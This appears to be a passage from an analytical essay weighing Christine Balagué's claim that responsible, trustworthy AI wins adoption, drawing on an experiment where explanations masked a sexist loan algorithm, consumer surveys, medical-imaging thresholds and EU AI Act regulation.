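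When invited to comment, 55% of the people who faced the sexist algorithm without an explanation criticised the decision, compared with 38% of those given the "what if" explanation. This explanation covers only things an applicant can change, so it never mentions gender. People who read it trusted the two algorithms about equally, with average trust of 3.7 for the sexist one and 3.6 for the other. With the Shapley explanation, which did show the effect of gender, trust was 3.3 for the sexist algorithm and 3.7 for the other.

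This is the best evidence here that an explanation can leave people trusting a system that doesn't deserve it, but it is not conclusive. Trust in the sexist algorithm was 3.38 with no explanation and 3.7 with the "what if" version, but John-Mathews does not treat the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.1). The fall in criticism is stronger evidence (p = 0.016), but it is one of twelve comparisons between an explanation and none. If explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would turn up about 18% of the time. Some people may also have complained less because they had learned from the explanation how to get the loan.

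With the points table, trust was 3.7 whether or not the algorithm was sexist, so the table did less to expose the sexism than one might expect. An error in the table may explain this. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the woman's seven scores add up to 243, above the 210 she needed, but the total given below the table is 201 because it uses six scores from the version without gender. If participants saw the same text, the table gave them a confusing explanation of why the algorithm refused her, and the experiment did not test the table fairly.

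John-Mathews's wider argument depends less on the exact figures. Companies often choose between explanations by testing them on users and keeping the most popular. If an explanation that leaves out gender attracts fewer complaints, a company will tend to choose it, even if nobody intends to hide anything. The same could happen to a company that aimed to improve perceived ethics. Balagué and Zhong advise marketers to focus on the ethics of machine learning, but a marketer who tracked only users' ratings could raise them without making the algorithm any fairer.

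He considers two remedies. Companies could test whether their explanations reveal discrimination by simulating a case, as he did. They would have to test many kinds of people, because readers differ in what they notice. Leaving aside the "what if" explanations, 62% of people with higher education criticised the sexist decision, against 46% who criticised the other one. Among people without higher education, the figures were 40% and 31%, a gap that could be due to chance. Alternatively, regulators could define what counts as an adequate explanation, and auditors could examine algorithms without relying on users' reactions, which would let them find discrimination even if no customer had complained.

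## Is trustworthy AI a condition for adoption?

If users can be content with an unfair system, and an explanation can hide the unfairness, companies have little commercial reason to build a fair one. Balagué thinks they have a good one, because people buy more readily from responsible companies. Her public argument, spread over several talks, articles and an interview, has two premises and a conclusion:

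1. Opaque or biased technology makes people reluctant to use it.
2. Responsible design removes that reluctance.
3. So a company that designs responsibly will sell more.

### How she made the case to companies

Balagué wrote *Why companies need to develop ethical algorithms* (2017) for the French edition of Harvard Business Review. According to its one-sentence translated abstract, companies that increasingly depend on data have to ask whether their algorithms are responsible. The abstract doesn't include a reason, so hers may have been commercial, legal or ethical.

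That year she also wrote about ethics for I'MTech, her institute's online magazine. In the French abstract of *L'éthique, grande oubliée des algorithmes ?* (2017), she argues that algorithms influence people's political opinions, moods and choices, and that they carry their developers' value judgements, usually without users knowing. Others may have contributed, since *Grazia Cecere*, I'MTech's profile of another researcher at her school, lists an article with almost the same title.

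The abstract fits badly with the first premise, because people can't be put off by a bias they haven't noticed. Balagué gives examples of hidden influence in *L'éthique des algorithmes en santé* (2017), her slides for a workshop in Toulouse. Users of a search engine don't realise that other people get different results for the same query. A biased ranking can shift the voting preferences of undecided people by 20% or more, and with some such rankings nobody notices the bias. A search engine that did this would lose users only if somebody found out and told them. People's reluctance to use a system therefore depends on publicity as well as on how bad the system is.

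Balagué connected ethics to sales more directly in a 2017 talk, *Comment développer la confiance en e-santé via une éthique des algorithmes* ("How to develop trust in e-health through an ethics of algorithms"). Its French abstract describes transparency and ethical questions as becoming important to the growth of the e-health market. She also asked how to reconcile ethics with innovation, so she evidently thought the two could conflict.

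Balagué made the argument most plainly in 2019, when the Good in Tech chair opened. She said in the I'MTech interview that companies that resist European rules on personal data must understand that "the more responsible technology is, the more they are accepted by ...". She added that responsible innovation would make consumers more likely to buy from a company.

If AI must be trustworthy to be adopted, companies have a reason to behave responsibly even without a law. Balagué wanted the chair to study whether responsible design inside companies works better than international regulation. But she pointed out that the GDPR, the European data protection law, had affected people working in Silicon Valley. The law would have had less to change if protecting privacy had already been profitable. She also said that responsibility must not slow innovation, or companies would not accept it.

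The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because responsible design costs money. If a watchmaker spends an extra €600,000 on protecting its customers' data and earns €40 on each watch, it needs to sell 15,000 more watches to break even. Balagué didn't estimate the costs or the extra sales in the interview. A rival could also advertise the same protection without paying for it, and most buyers couldn't tell the difference.

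### A condition or an advantage

Her argument could rest on the strong claim that people won't adopt a technology they don't trust, or on the weaker claim that trust makes them more likely to adopt it. If, for example, 60% of the people who trust a watchmaker buy its watch and 30% of those who distrust it also do, the strong claim is false, because many people buy the watch despite distrusting its maker. The weaker claim is still true if trust causes the difference.

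Balagué's words in the interview support the weak claim. "The more … the more" describes a tendency, and a consumer who is more likely to buy from a responsible company may still buy from an irresponsible one. The abstract of the e-health talk makes ethics sound more important to the market, but it doesn't present trust as a requirement either.

An example in Balagué's Toulouse slides shows why it would be hard to defend the strong claim that trust is a condition for adoption. APB was the national website through which French school-leavers applied to university. The state wanted it to make admissions more efficient and less opaque. According to Balagué, it left applicants unsure how much their grades counted, and when a course had too many candidates, it selected some at random. School-leavers who distrusted APB still used it because they had few other ways to get a place.

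The weak claim, that trust makes adoption more likely, is enough for advising companies if the effect is large. If 31% of distrustful people and 32% of trusting people would buy a watch, trust would help, but the extra sales would hardly pay for a redesign.

Balagué may since have come to emphasize regulation more. Her slides on recruitment algorithms cite work from 2022 and refer to the EU's AI Act as a draft, so they probably date between 2022 and 2024. She presents the draft law as a solution to AI's ethical problems and does not argue that responsible products sell better. However, the labour ministry's research department hosts the slides, and its audience has less use for sales advice than readers of a business magazine. Her Risk.net profile, *Christine Balagué*, lists AI ethics and risks and AI in the information sector as her subjects. Her focus has thus moved away from watches and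 glucose monitors, but this doesn't show whether she has changed her mind about what makes people adopt them.

### Worry about data or lack of use

In the 2019 interview, Balagué gave the European market for connected health objects as an example of reluctance. It was growing more slowly than expected, and she blamed consumers' worries about data. A year earlier, she had written that privacy was one of the obstacles for such products, but she thought the most important thing was that users saw real value in them.

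In the English text of the interview, Balagué attributes the slow growth to consumers' reluctance "to use collected data". She was talking about responsibility and data protection, so she probably meant that people were reluctant to let companies use their data. Taken literally, the phrase could also mean that people had no use for the figures their watches produced, which would agree with her earlier explanation.

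Both explanations can be true, for different people. As a simplification, suppose someone buys an object when

*V > P + pL*

where *V* is what the object is worth to her, *P* is its price, *p* is the probability she gives to the company misusing her data, and *L* is how bad that would be for her, in euros.

Suppose a woman values a €200 watch at €220, but thinks there is a 10% chance that her data will be misused, which would be as bad as losing €300. Her worry in effect adds €30 to the price, so she doesn't buy the watch. If the company convinces her that the chance is only 2%, the worry adds €6 and she buys it. Her neighbour values the watch at €120, so he won't buy it however well the company protects his data. A woman with diabetes who values a €600 glucose monitor at €1,500 will buy it even if she has the same €30 worry.

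Responsible design therefore wins over people who already nearly wanted the object. The poll that Balagué cited in 2018 suggests that many people were not that close, since only 35% saw the benefit of using connected objects to monitor their health. Her 2018 explanation probably accounts for more of the slow sales. Researchers could test this by offering the same watch to two random groups, with better data protection for one of them, and comparing how many people in each group buy it. Asking people why they didn't buy would be less reliable, because "I was worried about my privacy" may be an easier answer to give than "I would never have worn it".

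### What people accept from AI

Broader evidence on AI gives Balagué some support, though more for giving users control than for transparency. In *Not all AI is created equal*, the business school Esade describes a study by Meike Zehnle, Christian Hildebrand and Ana Valenzuela that combined 440 experiments on how consumers respond to AI, covering two decades and more than 76,000 people.

Consumers' resistance to AI has declined over time, especially since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and their average judgement of its usefulness has become almost neutral. Yet a chatbot that runs on a huge neural network is no easier to inspect than most earlier systems, which suggests that opacity was not the main obstacle. People more likely changed their minds because they had tried AI and found it useful, or because everyone around them was using it.

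Part of the decline may come from what researchers tested. People reacted much worse to AI presented as a robot than to AI under any other label. If recent experiments involve more chatbots and fewer robots, average resistance would fall even if nobody's attitude to either had changed. The experiments also measured people's responses to AI, which may differ from what they do with it over several months.

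People trusted AI considerably more when they felt they could override its decisions or opt out of them, and this is the result that best supports Balagué. Such control is a feature of responsible design, and her Toulouse slides include a similar recommendation from Cerna, the digital ethics committee she belonged to. Cerna wanted users to be able to use a system with its learning turned on or off, and to have at least one overall control over the source of the data it learns from. A company could offer these controls without explaining its algorithm.

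French evidence on distrust is older and weaker. CNIL's *Compte rendu table ronde ethique et numerique les algorithmes en debat*, an account of a January 2017 debate at the French data protection authority, describes a survey that gave people a definition of algorithms. Eighty per cent said algorithms were present in their daily lives, two thirds thought the process was only beginning, and three quarters regarded algorithms as an issue for society. Many people evidently lived with algorithms while thinking they deserved public debate, but that falls short of distrust. We also can't tell from the answers how many people had chosen the algorithms in their lives.

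Slides hosted by the AIS Initiative (2022) list reasons why companies hesitated to use AI. In France, 41% cited citizens' lack of trust, compared with 28% in Europe. The slides give the same two percentages for the statement that citizens are afraid of AI, so they may present a figure about companies' concerns as one about the public. If the figures describe companies, they show that many French firms believed distrust was holding AI back, but not whether they were right. More of them, 51%, worried about being liable for damage.

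A survey showing that AI users trust AI more than non-users do would not establish whether trust is a condition for adoption. For example, employers might give a chatbot to 500 people chosen at random from a group of 1,000, 40% of whom trust AI. If a third of the distrustful users then came to trust AI, trust among users would rise from 40% to 60%, while trust among non-users would stay at 40%. The survey would find a 20-point gap even though trust had no influence on who used the chatbot. The same gap could also appear because trusting people were keener to start using AI.

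### How Balagué could reply

Balagué could answer that many people who use AI have adopted it without appropriating it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day but never shows it a medical letter counts as a user in a survey, yet keeps it out of the part of their life where trust matters. This is a good reply because researchers can test it. If it is right, trust should be a better predictor of what people let an AI system do than of whether they use one.

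Balagué could also say that someone other than the user often decides whether to adopt an AI system. An employee may use an AI tool because her manager installed it, just as the school-leaver used APB because the state required it. Balagué's argument concerns consumers who can choose, so it applies less to recruitment, public services and much office work, where the person who bears the consequences isn't the customer.

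The experiments give some support to the reply about stakes. According to Esade, people respond most negatively to AI in areas such as transport, law and social welfare, and least negatively in business operations. They readily accept music recommendations. In the formula above, *L* is tiny for a bad song, so even a very suspicious listener has little reason to refuse.

Trust should then matter most in health, but illness also raises the value of help. Balagué's Toulouse slides describe a trial that Britain's National Health Service began in January 2017 with a chatbot from the start-up Babylon Health. For six months, 1.2 million people were to be able to use it instead of 111, the telephone line for less urgent problems. Someone with a fever at three in the morning has a lot to lose from bad advice, but also a strong reason to take whatever advice she can get. Both *V* and *L* are high,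 so the formula doesn't predict whether distrust will stop her from using the chatbot.

Together, these replies would narrow Balagué's claim to people who freely choose to rely on a technology for something important. The narrower claim is more plausible than one about adoption in general, but it is less useful to a company selling activity bracelets, whose customers mostly have little at stake.

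### Too much trust

Before she made the business case, Balagué had warned in the abstract of *Advocating for the fairness of algorithms* (2016, translated) that people might place too much confidence in the choices that algorithms recommend. The calculations may rest on false or approximate assumptions and still steer people who don't realise it. She also worried that society would use algorithms to try to solve social and economic problems that need other kinds of action.

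On this view, high adoption can be a bad sign. A company that persuades everyone to rely on a poor diagnostic app succeeds commercially but endangers its customers. The aim should be for people's trust in a system to match how trustworthy it is, which sometimes means persuading them to trust it less.

In her Toulouse slides, Balagué takes up an argument by Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson that algorithms contain value judgements. In medical imaging, for example, whoever designs a program to detect disease has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. According to the slides, doctors prefer false alarms to missed cases, while scientists prefer the reverse because scientific knowledge is cumulative.

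Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. With a cautious setting, the program finds nine of them and raises 90 false alarms. With a stricter setting, it finds seven and raises 20. The settings change what each result means:

| Setting | Scans flagged | Flagged scans with a tumour | Scans cleared | Cleared scans with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99 | 9 (1 in 11) | 901 | 1 (1 in 901) |
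| Strict | 27 | 7 (about 1 in 4) | 973 | 3 (about 1 in 324) |

A doctor should trust an all-clear more when it comes from the cautious program, and a warning more when it comes from the strict one. If she doesn't know the program's setting, she can't tell how much to trust either result, however accurate the program is overall. Balagué reproduces Cerna's recommendations that designers guard against people becoming dependent on a machine's decisions and make sure that a result doesn't automatically become a decision where a human was supposed to intervene.

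Telling the doctor about the setting would help, but Balagué did not think transparency always helps. She warns in her slides that a partial account of an algorithm can leave out important context, and that a study covers only one version of the algorithm, while programmers keep changing the code. Using other algorithms to examine it may create a new kind of opacity. She also lists self-censorship and anxiety among the possible consequences of transparency.

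These points count against the second premise of Balagué's business argument, because a woman who learns how much her watch reveals about her may stop wearing it.

### Regulation as a source of trust

People who can't check an algorithm may be able to trust someone who has checked it. In the 2016 abstract, Balagué suggests rating agencies, a body of experts that a regulator could call on, and laws requiring algorithms to be "loyal", which in French digital policy roughly means honest with users about how they work. France included the loyalty of platforms in its Digital Republic law of 7 October 2016. The National Digital Council had worked on the subject while Balagué was its vice-president.

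Outside checks could also fix the weakest part of the business case. If an auditor examines every watchmaker, a company that protects its customers' data can prove it, and buyers can reward it over rivals that only claim to. Buyers have to know about the audit, and the auditor has to be competent and independent. Otherwise, a certificate gives people another reason to trust a product that may not deserve it.

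Balagué's interviews with designers of recruitment algorithms suggest that law affects what companies do. The designers had clear legal duties on discrimination and personal data, and said they acted on both. They removed details such as age and sex from the criteria, consulted CNIL about their obligations and stored data on French or European servers. Recruiters were also very alert to data protection, and the designers discussed it with them at the start of a project. The designers may have exaggerated, since they were describing their own conduct. Still, the pattern looks more like a response to law than to demand from job applicants, who would probably have wanted explanations too.

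Balagué also took part in a round table on AI in clinical research, whose conclusions appeared in the journal *Therapies* in 2019. These conclusions are the group's and don't necessarily reflect her own view on each point. According to the abstract listed by Institut Louis Bachelier, the experts made 37 recommendations under four headings. They wanted researchers to measure the benefits of AI, regulators to build trust through suitable rules, employers to have access to people with technical skills, and the country to organise a secure national system for combining local health data.

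The order of the first two headings makes sense, since patients and doctors have little reason to trust an AI tool before anyone has shown that it works. But the group wanted trust in order to spread AI and make it more acceptable, whereas in 2016 Balagué had wanted safeguards partly because people already accepted too much. Rules could serve both purposes if they kept bad systems off the market, but weak rules could make people more accepting without making the systems safer.

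In a 2021 report, Théo Mercadal, John-Mathews and Balagué compared the European Commission's draft AI Act, published that April, with 567 ethical incidents involving AI from 2010 to 2021. They took the incidents from a collection by Charles Pownall and from the public AI Incident Database, and added measures of their own. According to the translated abstract, they wanted to find out whether the draft matched what companies did with AI and how it could be improved. The abstract includes no findings, such as how many of the incidents the draft would have covered.

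For each incident, a researcher can ask whether the law would have banned the system, imposed duties on its maker or left it alone. This is a better test than asking whether the law sounds strict. But a database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A chatbot that insults people will probably make the news, while a recruitment algorithm that quietly rejects older applicants may not. A law designed around known incidents could therefore miss the hidden bias that Balagué warned about in 2017. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared.

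The AI Act has since become law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A job applicant who trusts a recruitment algorithm because Europe regulates AI may therefore be relying on duties that the algorithm's maker doesn't have to meet yet.
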